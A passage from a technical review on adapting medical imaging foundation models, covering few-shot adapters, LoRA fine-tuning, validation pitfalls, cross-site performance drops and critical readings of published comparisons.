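where τ is a constant from pretraining (the inverse of the scale α). Their method, SS-Text+, lowers λ for classes with more examples, so the sentence counts for less as images accumulate. A class with no examples keeps its text embedding and remains available as an answer. A final step pushes the classes' weights apart.

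The study compared methods on nine tasks covering tissue slides, retinal images and chest X-rays. The table shows balanced accuracy with an average of four labelled images per class, first with equal numbers per class and then with classes sampled at their natural frequency.

| Method | Equal classes | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear probe | 59.0% | 54.4% |
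| TIP-Adapter, without training | 60.8% | 37.7% |
| TIP-Adapter, with training | 63.1% | 50.0% |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0% | 60.2% |

The linear probe in this comparison also started from the text embeddings, but no penalty kept it near them during its 300 training steps. Its weaker results with unequal classes suggest that this starting point alone is not enough. With classes at their natural frequency, SS-Text+ had its largest lead over the linear probe on retinal images (61.7% against 54.4%).

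TIP-Adapter is one of several adapters, add-ons that combine evidence from text and labelled images. It stores the embeddings of the labelled images, compares a new image with them, and adds the similarity to the new image's text-based score. When the classes differed in size, the version without training scored 12 points lower than zero-shot use, probably because the common classes had more stored images and therefore a higher total similarity.

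Prompt tuning changes the text prompt and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The developer puts a list of learned vectors before the class name, in place of words such as "a chest radiograph with". *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure, which typically uses 16 images per class. Training adjusts only these vectors, but calculating each adjustment requires backpropagation through the text encoder, so the developer needs the model's weights.

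Prompt tuning with sixteen vectors of 512 numbers would require learning 8,192 values, many more than in the linear probe, and a clinician can't read the learned prompt as a sentence. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues note that adapters perform about as well and train orders of magnitude faster. Prompt tuning also often makes a model's confidence less reliable.

### Labels hidden in the settings

The learning rate, the number of training steps and λ largely determine which of the many possible solutions the developer gets. Suppose a researcher trains an add-on on eight labelled images, four in each of two classes, but tries 20 values of λ and keeps the one that works best on 500 labelled validation images. The add-on then depends on 508 labels. A hospital with only eight labelled images can't choose λ this way and has no reason to expect the published accuracy.

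Some studies use a validation set as small as the training set, but this doubles the number of labels needed. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that a linear probe gained more when they added those images to the training set and used settings fixed in advance. With eight labelled images, another option would be to test each one with a probe trained on the other seven. This would need no extra labels, but the measured accuracy could change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points, which is too coarse for choosing settings.

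Hospitals can supply unlabelled images much more easily than labelled ones. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses fixed settings and no validation set, and adds 24 unlabelled images per class.

In-context learning can also use more labelled cases than appear in the prompt. *Prompt Triage* (2025) includes an automatic search that samples many small sets of labelled examples and keeps the set with the highest score. The chosen prompt may contain only a few cases, but the search also used every labelled case needed for scoring. A fair report of a few-shot method gives the number of labels in the prompt or training set, in the pool that supplied the examples, and in the data used to choose the settings.

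### Outlining liver tumours with a few annotated slices

Few-shot segmentation uses outlined images instead of class labels. In Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-guided few-shot liver and tumor segmentation*, someone at the new hospital outlines the tumour on a few CT slices. An encoder computes a list of features for each small region, and the program averages the features inside each outline and then averages across slices:

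tumour prototype = (1/K) × Σ (mean features inside the tumour on slice i)

To make a tumour prototype, the program averages image features within each annotated slice and then across slices, so a small tumour has as much influence as a large one. It makes prototypes for the other classes in a similar way, compares each region of a new slice with the prototypes by cosine similarity, and refines the resulting outline. A chat model also describes the annotated tumours in words, and the program uses the description to strengthen some image features and weaken others. The segmentation model's weights don't change at the new hospital.

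The models had already been trained on the fully outlined scans of LiTS, a public collection of liver CTs, so the method is few-shot only with respect to the new hospital. Another public collection, 3DIRCADb, with 20 CT scans, stood in for that hospital.

Conventional networks trained on LiTS did badly on the new collection. MedNeXt's Dice score for tumours fell from 83.9% to 6.8%, and the best of the networks, TransUNet, reached 28.6%. Chen and colleagues' method reached 40.6% with five annotated slices. The comparison favours their method, because the conventional networks received no annotated slices from the new collection.

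A Dice score of 40.6% is also too low for planning treatment. By a standard measure that discards the worst 5% of boundary errors, the predicted tumour outlines were still off by about 60 mm on average. The version with the best tumour result scored 78.4% on the whole liver. Another version, which used a description of the liver instead of the tumour, scored 81.6% on the liver but only 27.1% on tumours. The paper's headline improvements for liver and tumour therefore come from different versions.

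### How much depends on the draw

Chen and colleagues also repeated the tumour test with five random selections of annotated slices. The average for five slices was slightly lower in these runs than in the main comparison.

| Annotated slices | Average tumour Dice at the new site | Standard deviation across draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1% | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 29.1% | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 34.7% | 6.3 points |
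| 5 | 38.3% | 14.8 points |
| 10 | 28.8% | 6.4 points |

With five slices, any result between about 24% and 53% would be unsurprising. A hospital that annotates five slices gets one result from this range and can't tell where in the range it falls without more annotated scans. Ten slices did worse than five by 9.5 points on average, but the standard error of that gap is about 7 points, so it doesn't show that more annotation hurts.

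The wound study shows a similar dependence on the labelled pool. Martvel and colleagues drew five random pools of about 118 photographs from a second, harder collection. The two best models averaged about 53%, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. On the first collection, with pools of about 305 photographs, their standard deviation was only about 2 points.

Part of such a spread can come from randomness in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues tested ten fixed sets of examples per task but sampled only one answer for each case, and they point out that their spread includes this noise. Running the same set several times separates the noise from the effect of which examples were chosen.

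Performance averaged over many random draws of examples may not match the performance of the one set a hospital uses. The team should therefore use the development cases to choose a set, freeze it, and run it on the untouched test cases. The confidence interval from that test applies to the frozen set even if the draw was unusually good or bad, but not to another set of the same size.

Freezing an in-context setup means recording the example images, their labels and order, the wording of the prompt and the model version. If the software picks similar examples for each patient, the team has to freeze the whole labelled pool, the encoder and the selection rule, because adding new cases would change the prompts. For an add-on, the team records its trained weights, the encoder version and the image processing.

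A clinician can rely on a few-shot result to the extent that the team tested this exact combination of model and examples on local patients. The same test should show that the model does better with the examples than without them and, where the software selects similar cases, better than a simple vote among those cases' labels. At least two readers should check the examples' labels, since one mistake among eight is an error rate of 12.5%. Correcting a label changes the tool, so the team has to test it again.

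## Fine-tuning on a small curated dataset

Unlike a linear probe, fine-tuning changes the features the model extracts, so it may help where the pretrained model handles a sign or type of scan badly. It usually needs more labelled cases than a probe, and it can damage abilities the model had before.

The team works in this order:

1. Collect the cases and label them.
2. Divide them by patient into training, validation and test sets, and keep at least one hospital out of training altogether.
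3. Choose which weights to train.
4. Train the model, and use the validation cases to decide when to stop.
5. Set the operating threshold on the validation cases.
6. Freeze everything and run the test cases once.

The development set now has two parts. The model learns from the training cases, and the team uses the validation cases to make its choices. A team with data from only one hospital can hold back its most recent patients for the test, but the result won't show how the model performs elsewhere.

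### Labels, rare diseases and scanners

Random labelling mistakes mostly make learning slower. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model learns them. If a hospital's reports rarely mention small effusions, a model tuned on labels from those reports will tend to call small effusions normal. A test with labels from the same reports will count those answers as correct.

Labels in large datasets usually come from radiology reports because nobody could reread so many scans. *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* (Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract labels for 156 diagnoses from the reports of one US health system. For each diagnosis, two experts checked two studies with the label and two without. They compared the labels with the reports, so they could catch extraction errors but not findings that the original radiologist had missed.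 The sample was also too small to show that the labels for any single diagnosis were reliable. If 20% of the positive labels for a diagnosis were wrong, both of those checked would still be correct 64% of the time. A team with a few hundred cases can have radiologists label them from the images, and should do so at least for the test set.

Phuntsho and colleagues point out that when few scans are positive, as with rare diseases, training can bias a model towards calling everything normal. One remedy is to show the model the rare cases more often. Kondepudi and colleagues did this when they trained a report-writing model, sampling studies at random but giving those with rare diagnoses a higher chance of being drawn. Their 444,188 draws included about 270,000 different studies, and the rest were repeats.

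Oversampling a rare disease repeats images without adding patients. If a dataset has ten patients with the disease and training shows each of them fifty times, the model can memorise those ten. Oversampling also inflates the model's scores for that disease. If half the training images show a disease that only 2% of patients have, a score of 80% that was accurate for the training mix would correspond to a probability of about 7.5% in the clinic. The validation set should therefore keep the real mix of patients, or the team has to correct for the difference.

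More labels help, but with diminishing returns. Kondepudi and colleagues found that the F1 of classifiers trained on frozen encoders rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of positive examples. Going from 100 positives to 1,000 would then raise F1 about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

The most dangerous curation error is to take positive and negative images from different places. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which COVID-19 classifiers depended on scanner artefacts. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun, 2026) used a public Chinese mammography collection in which about 70% of images show cancer and a public British one in which 16% do. If someone pooled the two, a program that recognised only which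 collection an image came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.70.

Before training, the team should count positives and negatives for each hospital, scanner and year. If one scanner supplied nearly all the positives, the team needs negatives from that scanner too. Even when positives and negatives match on the recorded details, the images can still contain shortcuts, and the team needs separate tests to find them.

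Splitting by patient matters more for a small dataset than for a very large one. Kondepudi and colleagues split their data by date, so about a third of the test patients also had earlier scans in the training set. Removing those patients left the overall results largely unchanged. By contrast, patient overlap clearly inflated the results in Li and Oluwadare's brain tumour study, where the training set contained slices from only about 200 patients.

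### What to train, and how LoRA works

Training only the last layers, which turn the model's features into an answer, takes the least computation. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the model cannot learn to extract fine details that those layers discard. Full fine-tuning can change every weight but needs the most memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains few parameters but can still alter the computation in any layer.

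Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the idea that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to each weight matrix. If W₀ is one of the original matrices, the tuned model uses

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ stays frozen, and training adjusts only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, A is a 16 by 4,096 matrix that reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers. B is a 4,096 by 16 matrix that expands those 16 numbers into a correction to the layer's 4,096 outputs. The rank limits how complicated the correction can be.

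| | Numbers to train |
|---|---|
| Full matrix, 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| B and A at rank 16, 2 × 4,096 × 16 | 131,072 (0.78%) |

B starts as all zeros, so before the first training step the tuned model behaves exactly like the original. The program multiplies BA by a constant divided by the rank, which sets the strength of the correction. After training, the team can add the scaled BA to W₀ once and run the model at its usual speed, then subtract it later if they want the original back.

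LoRA saves memory mainly because the computer doesn't have to store the data it would need to update the frozen weights. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file with the trained matrices took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. The file works only with the exact base model it was trained on, so a hospital has to keep a record of both.

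A model can still overfit when fewer parameters are trained. With 32 layers and four such matrices in each, a model would have 16.8 million LoRA parameters, far more than the number of patients in a small dataset.

LoRA often preserves earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning, but this too depends on the settings. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that after long training on computer code, language models scored 0.617 on earlier skills with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, LoRA at a high rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes settings under which LoRA forgot more, although both methods did equally well on the new task. Both papers studied text models, so they give an imaging team a reason to try LoRA first but no assurance that it will preserve earlier abilities in an imaging model.

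The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, can determine whether fine-tuning works. Gabbualoy and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, to detect breast cancer. Its AUROC was about 0.60 at two higher learning rates and 0.813 at a lower one, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model is unsuited to the task.

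### When to stop and where to set the threshold

Training makes many passes through the same cases. The error on the training cases usually keeps falling, while the error on the validation cases falls at first and then rises as the model starts to memorise the training cases. The team saves a snapshot of the model after each pass and keeps the one that does best on the validation cases.

Choosing the snapshot that scores highest on a set of images biases its score on those images upwards, as does choosing the best of eight prompts. Gabbualoy and colleagues trained for ten passes and kept the snapshot with the highest validation AUROC. They apparently calculated their main US results on the same 714 images, so those results are probably slightly too high.

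Next the team chooses the threshold. If it wants 90% sensitivity and has 50 positive validation cases, it picks the score that 45 of them exceed. With few positives, this threshold is unreliable. Kondepudi and colleagues set a separate threshold for each diagnosis using 722 CT studies, in which a disease with 1% prevalence would appear about seven times.

The team tests the model last, after all tuning is finished. If a disappointing result leads them to change the learning rate, add training cases or move the threshold, the test set has become a validation set, and they need new cases for the next test.

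### Mapping arteries with 30 scans

Surgeons can rebuild a breast after a mastectomy using skin and fat from the lower abdomen. They first study a CT scan to find the perforators, small arteries that run through the abdominal muscle and supply this tissue. Reviewing the scan can take up to two hours per patient.

In *AI-based planning for DIEAP flap procedures*, Andrade, Loução and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this planning with 30 scans from one centre in Lisbon. They used conventional image processing to trace a rough line along each artery, then used points on that line to prompt a segmentation model to outline the vessel. They first compared three models zero-shot on 20 scans. nnInteractive, a model for outlining structures in 3D scans, had the highest average Dice score at 0.147, followed by SAM 2 at 0.095 and MedSAM-2 at 0.075. The difference between nnInteractive and SAM 2 was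 not statistically significant.

The team then fine-tuned nnInteractive on the same 20 scans, using cross-validation to choose the settings. This method rotates which scans are used for training and which for validation, so it suits a dataset too small for a separate validation set. For the final test, the team used ten other scans that had not been used to choose or tune the model.

The reported result leaves out one of those ten patients, because the tuned model found no artery at all in that scan.

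| Nine test patients | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score | 0.174 | 0.265 |
| Mean distance between outlines | 10.0 mm | 12.5 mm |
| Median distance between outlines | 10.1 mm | 7.5 mm |

Andrade and colleagues excluded the patient to keep the comparison fair, but a surgeon would count a scan in which the model found no arteries as a failure. Giving that scan a Dice score of zero lowers the tuned model's average from 0.265 to 0.24. With one complete failure in ten patients, the true failure rate could be from 2% to 40%.

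The failure also shows that fine-tuning can make a model miss structures it previously detected. The patient's arteries were very thin and appeared as separate bright spots. The original model marked some of these spots, but the tuned model left them out. Andrade and colleagues think this happened because the tuned model had learned from the training scans that arteries are continuous.

Even for the other nine patients, the outlines are too inaccurate to plan an operation. The measured length of an artery's path through the muscle was off by 11.6 mm on average, a large error given that surgeons prefer a path shorter than 40 mm. The program also measured where the arteries emerge relative to the navel, but it matched arteries to the radiology report in only six of the nine patients. The reported errors, 6 mm vertically and 12.5 mm horizontally, exclude every artery it missed. The outlines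 might serve as drafts for a person to correct, but the study did not measure whether that would save time.

### Overfitting and lost skills

A wide gap between training and validation results is the usual sign of overfitting. Large differences between repeated training runs are another warning. Gabbualoy and colleagues fine-tuned Rad-DINO, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays, three times with different random starting points. Its AUROC averaged 0.703 with a standard deviation of 0.047, and they concluded that the model had not learned the task.

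A team that tests a fine-tuned model only on the new task won't notice any loss of earlier skills. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) describes a check in which a model is tuned on one medical dataset, tuned again on pathology questions, and then retested on the first dataset. Accuracy fell by 5% with the paper's own variant of LoRA, which was designed to limit forgetting. A hospital can do the same by running a fixed set of older tasks before and after each round of tuning.

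Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow medical task can weaken even a basic skill such as following instructions. The model might, for example, write a full report when asked for a yes or no. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), Lyu, Peng and colleagues combined the weights of models to recover much of the lost ability while keeping the medical knowledge.

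McLaughlin and colleagues compared two medical models with their general counterparts on four tasks, with 100 images each. For brain tumours, MedGemma had an F1 of 83%, compared with 70% for the general Gemma, but LLaVA-Med had 25%, compared with 66% for LLaVA. LLaVA-Med and LLaVA also differ in version, so medical training may not explain the whole gap. The medical models' developers trained on far more data than a hospital would have, and the medical training still did not reliably help.

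LLaVA-Med failed completely to distinguish chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without it, although its accuracy could look moderate. It was right on exactly 50 of the 100 images with each of six prompts. Half of the images showed pneumonia, and the F1 scores imply that the model gave every image the same answer within each prompt. That answer was negative for two prompts and positive for the other four.

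### Losing the habit of declining to answer

Tuning data usually contain a definite answer for every image, so a model may learn to give one even when the image does not support it. McLaughlin and colleagues asked Gemma and MedGemma, a version of Gemma tuned on medical data, for a one-word answer on whether each of 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia. Gemma gave no clear answer for 84 and was right on 15 of the other 16. MedGemma answered all but one, with 72 right and 27 wrong.

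This does not show that medical training removes caution in general. When the prompt did not ask for a one-word answer, MedGemma gave no clear answer 38% of the time and Gemma 20%, averaged over all four tasks. The wording of the prompt had at least as much influence as the training. The effect of medical tuning also varies among text models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medically tuned models were less safe than their general versions, while a fourth was safer.

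Developers can include examples in which the model should decline to answer or correct the user. *CRAFT* (2026) reports on a model tuned with degraded images whose correct answer was "unknown". After tuning, the model abstained more often overall, but it gave definite answers to some images on which it had previously abstained. An increase in abstentions can therefore hide new errors, so developers should compare the model's answers before and after tuning case by case.

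*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a chat model for brain scans whose training included examples that corrected false assumptions in the user's question. On 320 studies that radiologists had reported as normal, Neuro-VL avoided inventing a serious abnormality 96.1% of the time when the question was neutral and 95.6% when the question assumed that one was present. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 87.7% to 64.1%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much the corrective examples helped.

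To check whether fine-tuning has made a model answer when it should decline, a team should add unanswerable cases, such as scans that are blurred or show the wrong body part, to its test set and count how often the model declines them before and after tuning.

### The same model at another hospital

Gabbualoy and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model that works on data from its original source but fails on data from elsewhere. They fine-tuned five image encoders on a US collection of digitised film mammograms. The five included ResNet-50, a conventional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and two foundation models pretrained on mammograms, Mammo-CLIP and Mammo-FM. They then dropped Rad-DINO and ran the remaining four models on images from three other countries without further training.

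| Test images | Share with cancer | ResNet-50's AUROC | Best model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, film, 714 images | 40% | 0.867 | 0.867 (ResNet-50) |
| China, digital, 1,032 images | 70% | 0.568 | 0.612 (Mammo-CLIP) |
| India, mixed digital, 509 images | 23% | 0.547 | 0.644 (Mammo-CLIP) |
| UK, film, 322 images | 16% | 0.630 | 0.681 (Mammo-FM) |

Every model lost between 0.165 and 0.320 in every country. At 95% specificity, ResNet-50 detected 47% of the cancers in the US images and 11% in the Indian images. Random scoring would detect 5%. Pretraining on mammograms helped somewhat in China and India, but no model was good enough to use in any of the three countries.

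The study cannot show what caused the drop, because the collections differ in X-ray detector, patients, source of the labels and share of cancers. The share of cancers alone would not change the AUROC, but a collection with many cancers may also contain different kinds of cancer and different healthy patients. The inflation of the US result is far too small to account for the losses.

Drops this large are not typical. Gabbualoy and colleagues cite a review of 89 radiology AI studies in which the median AUROC loss at new sites was about 0.03. They also cite another mammography model that fell from 0.83 to 0.76 when researchers moved it from the US to Australia. A hospital can't tell in advance how large the drop will be. It can't detect the drop from the output either, because the model returns the same kind of score for every image. Detecting it requires testing the model on local cases with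 known answers.

### Pretraining on a health system's own scans

A hospital with enough scans can go further and pretrain a model on them. Kondepudi and colleagues did this at Michigan Medicine, training NeuroVFM on 566,915 head and neck CT and MRI studies from two decades of routine care. The model learned without labels, by predicting the features of the hidden part of each scan from the visible part, with most of the scan hidden. Results from pretraining at this scale do not carry over to a hospital that tunes a model on a few hundred cases.

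Kondepudi and colleagues then kept the encoder frozen and trained classifiers on its features for the 156 diagnoses. On later patients from the same health system, the average AUROC was 0.927 for CT and 0.925 for MRI. Classifiers trained on features from DINOv3, an encoder trained only on everyday images, came within about 0.022 of those scores. The choice of encoder made only a modest difference when there were hundreds of thousands of labelled studies to train the classifiers.

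To write reports, the team connected the encoder to an open-weight language model and trained the two to work together. They compared the result with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 studies that experts had selected and checked. A separate language model read each generated report and classified the patient as unremarkable, routine or urgent. Its classifications were correct more often with NeuroVFM's reports than with GPT-5's (by 11 percentage points) or Claude's (by 20). An expert found errors in the key findings of 10% of NeuroVFM's reports and 20% of GPT-5's.

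The comparison somewhat favours NeuroVFM. The general models received every other slice as small 2D images, up to about 360 slices for GPT-5 and 96 for Claude, while NeuroVFM processed whole volumes. Giving the general models more series improved their accuracy only slightly, so the limit on the number of series probably does not explain the gap. The experts who judged the reports also co-wrote the paper, though they did not know which model wrote each report.

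For one week in January 2026, the team also ran NeuroVFM and GPT-5 on every new head and neck study, without using the output in care. NeuroVFM's reports did not mention the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, a sensitivity of 86.5%, so nothing in them would have prompted a clinician to look at those scans early. GPT-5's reports missed almost four times as many.

Results from Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, suggest how narrow such a lead can be. On nearly 32,000 questions with fixed answers about brain scans, GPT-5.4 scored about 7 points higher than NeuroVFM. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, which may explain part of the reversal. The task had also changed, since Kondepudi and colleagues had tuned their model with a single instruction, to list the key positive findings, while the new questions covered locations, features and diagnoses.

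### Testing again after each retraining

A clinician can trust a fine-tuned model to do about as well as it did in testing if the patients, scanners and questions are similar. The test cases usually resemble the tuning data, so a good result gives little reason to trust the model on a new scanner, in a children's ward or for a different finding until someone has tested it there. This is true even if the original foundation model did well on those cases, because tuning may have changed how it handles them.

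Every retraining makes a new model with different weights, even if it only adds 50 cases or repeats the same training with a different random start. The new model may have the same average accuracy but fail on different patients. Retraining can also change the tool's regulatory status.

Before replacing the old version of the model, the team should run both versions on the same recent cases, none of them used to train either version, and have a radiologist review every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. The team also has to set the threshold again, since the same score may not mean the same thing in the new version.

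## Choosing a mode from comparisons on the same task

A fair comparison of modes uses the same base model and test cases, and counts every label each mode needed. Otherwise, differences in patients, models and tuning effort get mixed up with the effect of the mode. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions, but several come close enough to be useful.

### BiomedCLIP in three modes on the same chest X-rays

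*Interpreting Biomedical VLMs on High-Imbalance Out-of-Distributions* (Sadman, Zulkernine and Kwan, 2025) compared BiomedCLIP zero-shot, with a linear probe and fully fine-tuned. It used IU-Xray, a collection of 7,470 chest radiographs from Indiana that BiomedCLIP had not been trained on. The 14 labels were assigned from the reports by CheXbert, a program that is right about 80% of the time. They are very uneven, with about 2,400 examples of "no finding" and only 20 of pneumothorax.

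The team trained on 70% of the data, validated on 10% and tested on 20%.

| F1 on the test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.216 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| Lung opacity | 0.314 | 0.177 | 0.354 |
| Atelectasis | 0.135 | 0.410 | 0.091 |
| Pneumonia | 0.042 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.000 |
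| Overall, as reported | 0.105 | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| Overall, recalculated from all 14 labels | 0.140 | 0.200 | 0.171 |

Zero-shot use was clearly the worst overall. BiomedCLIP predicted too many findings and did not get the complete set of labels right for any image.

Sadman and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning gave the best overall results, but their figures don't clearly support this. The overall F1 should be the average of the 14 label scores, and the probe has the higher average. It is also unclear which method got every label correct on more images, because the probe's share is 14.3% in the results table but 4.3% in the text, compared with 13.4% for fine-tuning.

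The fine-tuned model found no true cases for seven of the 14 labels, though a lower threshold might have recovered some of them. The test set probably held only about four pneumothoraces, which is too few to judge any mode on that label. Finding one of them, with no false alarms, would have raised the F1 for pneumothorax from 0 to 0.40.

A probe leaves the model's features intact, which is a better reason to choose it over full fine-tuning than the time it saves. The probe took 6 minutes to train and full fine-tuning took 15. For a model of this size, that difference is trivial next to the work of labelling thousands of radiographs.

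### PairDx and an easier task

Fine-tuning produced a much larger gain in Aljuhani, Dahab and Alsenani (2025), *Enhancing Document Classification Through Multimodal Image-Text Classification*. Their dataset, PairDx, has 22,665 images with captions from published case reports. The task is to sort them into six types: radiology, endoscopy, eye images, medical photographs, charts and electrical recordings such as ECGs.

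| Model | Accuracy on 3,550 test images |
|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 61.2% |
| BiomedCLIP, zero-shot | 66.3% |
| CLIP, fully fine-tuned | 93% |
| Small network using images and captions | 94% |

These scores measure how well a model recognises the type of image, not how well it detects disease. A person without medical training could sort many of these images by type. A hospital could still use such a model to check that an image is a chest radiograph before sending it to a pneumonia model.

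The wording of the prompts may explain part of the zero-shot failure. CLIP recognised 95% of endoscopy images but only 15% of electrical recordings, which the dataset calls "electrography". CLIP's pretraining data probably contained the word "electrocardiogram" far more often than "electrography". Fine-tuning raised recognition of electrical recordings to 90%, but Aljuhani and colleagues did not run a linear probe, so it is unclear how much of the gain required changing the encoders.

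The small network's one-point lead is too small to matter, but it trained in 18 minutes, compared with 66 for CLIP. Captions, some of which name the type of image, helped the network, so a hospital whose images have no captions could not expect the same result.

### Checking the brain tumour study

Das and Singh (2025), in *Few-Shot and Zero-Shot Learning for MRI Brain Tumor Classification*, classified MRI slices as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or normal. They report 85% accuracy for a five-shot method, 42% for fine-tuning and 30% for zero-shot CLIP. Taken at face value, these figures make few-shot use the clear choice.

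The zero-shot result contains the most obvious error. Das and Singh report an AUROC of about 0.29 for CLIP and call this "good but imperfect discrimination". Guessing gives 0.5, and reversing CLIP's scores would raise its AUROC to about 0.71. The results table also lists 0.29 as CLIP's average sensitivity, so the AUROC may be a copying mistake.

CLIP's accuracy of 30% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four equal classes. That small advantage is doubtful, because the accuracies listed for the four classes (20%, 28%, 22% and 32%) average 25.5%. The paper also gives the size of the zero-shot test set variously as 3,000, 1,000 and 40 images. If it was 40, the 95% confidence interval around 30% is 18% to 45%.

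The 85% result has a different problem. The five-shot method averages the embeddings of five labelled images per class and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. But Das and Singh first trained the network that produces the embeddings on about 1,000 labelled images from each of the four classes used in the test. The fine-tuned network had only five images per class, so the 43-point gap is between a method that used thousands of labels and one that used 20.

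Das and Singh also make a fairer comparison, using the same conventional network, ResNet-50, with and without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, they classified images by their distance from the average of five labelled examples per class. They call this "zero-shot", which is misleading because it uses 20 labels. With so few labels, the unchanged network did better, reaching 54% compared with 42% when they fine-tuned it on five images per class.

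### Does fine-tuning make a model less robust?

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on images with 40 kinds of degradation, including noise, blur, compression and metal streaks on CT. For one task, they fine-tuned MedGemma with LoRA to draw a box around a named finding. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes. For another task, models answered questions about images zero-shot.

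| Model | Task | Mode | Clean images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | Locating findings | LoRA | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | Locating findings | LoRA | 69.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Answering questions | Zero-shot | 67.0% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Answering questions | Zero-shot | 50.0% | About 44% |

MedGemma lost only 3.1 points on the zero-shot questions. Cui and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but reduces robustness, while zero-shot use preserves the original model's stability.

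That conclusion doesn't follow, because no model did the same task in both modes. Noise can hide the fine detail needed to draw an accurate box, but the organ in an image may be easy to identify even when the image is blurred. Gemini lost 36 points without any fine-tuning, nearly as many as the tuned models.

General models used zero-shot located findings correctly at most 10% of the time on clean images, so their accuracy could not fall much when images were degraded. The tuned MedGemma's accuracy fell much more but stayed above 10% on degraded images. A hospital that needs findings located would therefore still prefer the tuned model.

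The paper's segmentation experiments compare forms of fine-tuning on the same task but include no untuned model. They measure overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. When images were degraded, overlap fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Most of this difference comes from one of the two models, SAM-Med2D. With the other, MedSAM, overlap fell less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on three of five datasets under general degradation such as noise and blur.

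LoRA also did worse on clean images. For brain tumours, MedSAM's overlap was 0.762 with LoRA and 0.878 with full fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues used one learning rate for every method, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that LoRA is inherently fragile, but they are a reason to include full fine-tuning in a comparison when a team has the resources.

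A team can test the effect of fine-tuning directly by adding realistic noise, blur and compression to its development images, then running the model on the same task before and after tuning. The team should report the model's accuracy on the degraded images as well as the drop in accuracy the degradation causes.

### The case for broad models

A tool that detects only pneumothorax leaves the rest of the radiograph for someone else to read. Carey, in *Experts propose generalist radiology AI framework*, reports on a commentary in *Radiology* in which Siddhant Dogra of NYU Langone Health and colleagues argue that radiologists still have to review and edit every examination because task-specific tools are so narrow. They expect broader models to produce usable reports and save more time.

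The strongest recent example is RADAR, which Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou described in *An expert-level generalist AI for abdominal CT diagnosis* (*Science*, September 18, 2026). According to its Hugging Face page, RADAR learned from more than 400,000 contrast-enhanced CT examinations and their reports, without manual labels. During training, it matched each organ with the part of the report about it.

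RADAR's average AUROC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 examinations, covering 146 conditions in 18 organs, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report. On scans from 300 patients, it outperformed 23 of 26 radiologists on average. In practice, doctors would also have the patient's history and laboratory results.

Broad pretraining can also reduce the data needed to build a specialist model. *Pillar-0* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.95 for brain haemorrhage with one-twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

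### The case for specialist models

DAMO Academy says that a model for a single disease typically takes two years to train and does not generalise to other diseases. But it also says that the main strength of such models is precision, while that of broad models is coverage, and it expects each to suit different clinical settings. Two results support the case for specialised models: the small network roughly matched BiomedCLIP on pneumonia and tuberculosis, and NeuroVFM, which covers only the head and neck, wrote more accurate reports than GPT-5.

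Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*, tested whether RADAR could also distinguish between diseases. RADAR scores each finding separately, so it can give high scores to both liver cancer and haemangioma, a harmless tumour of blood vessels. The team first took the highest of RADAR's four liver tumour scores as the diagnosis. They then froze the model, trained a linear probe on its liver features from 517 patients, and tested the probe by cross-validation. They also tried both methods on 82 scans from another hospital.

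| RADAR | Accuracy | Cancers called haemangioma |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, zero-shot | 54.4% | 129 of 421 |
| First hospital, linear probe | 79.9% | 5 of 421 |
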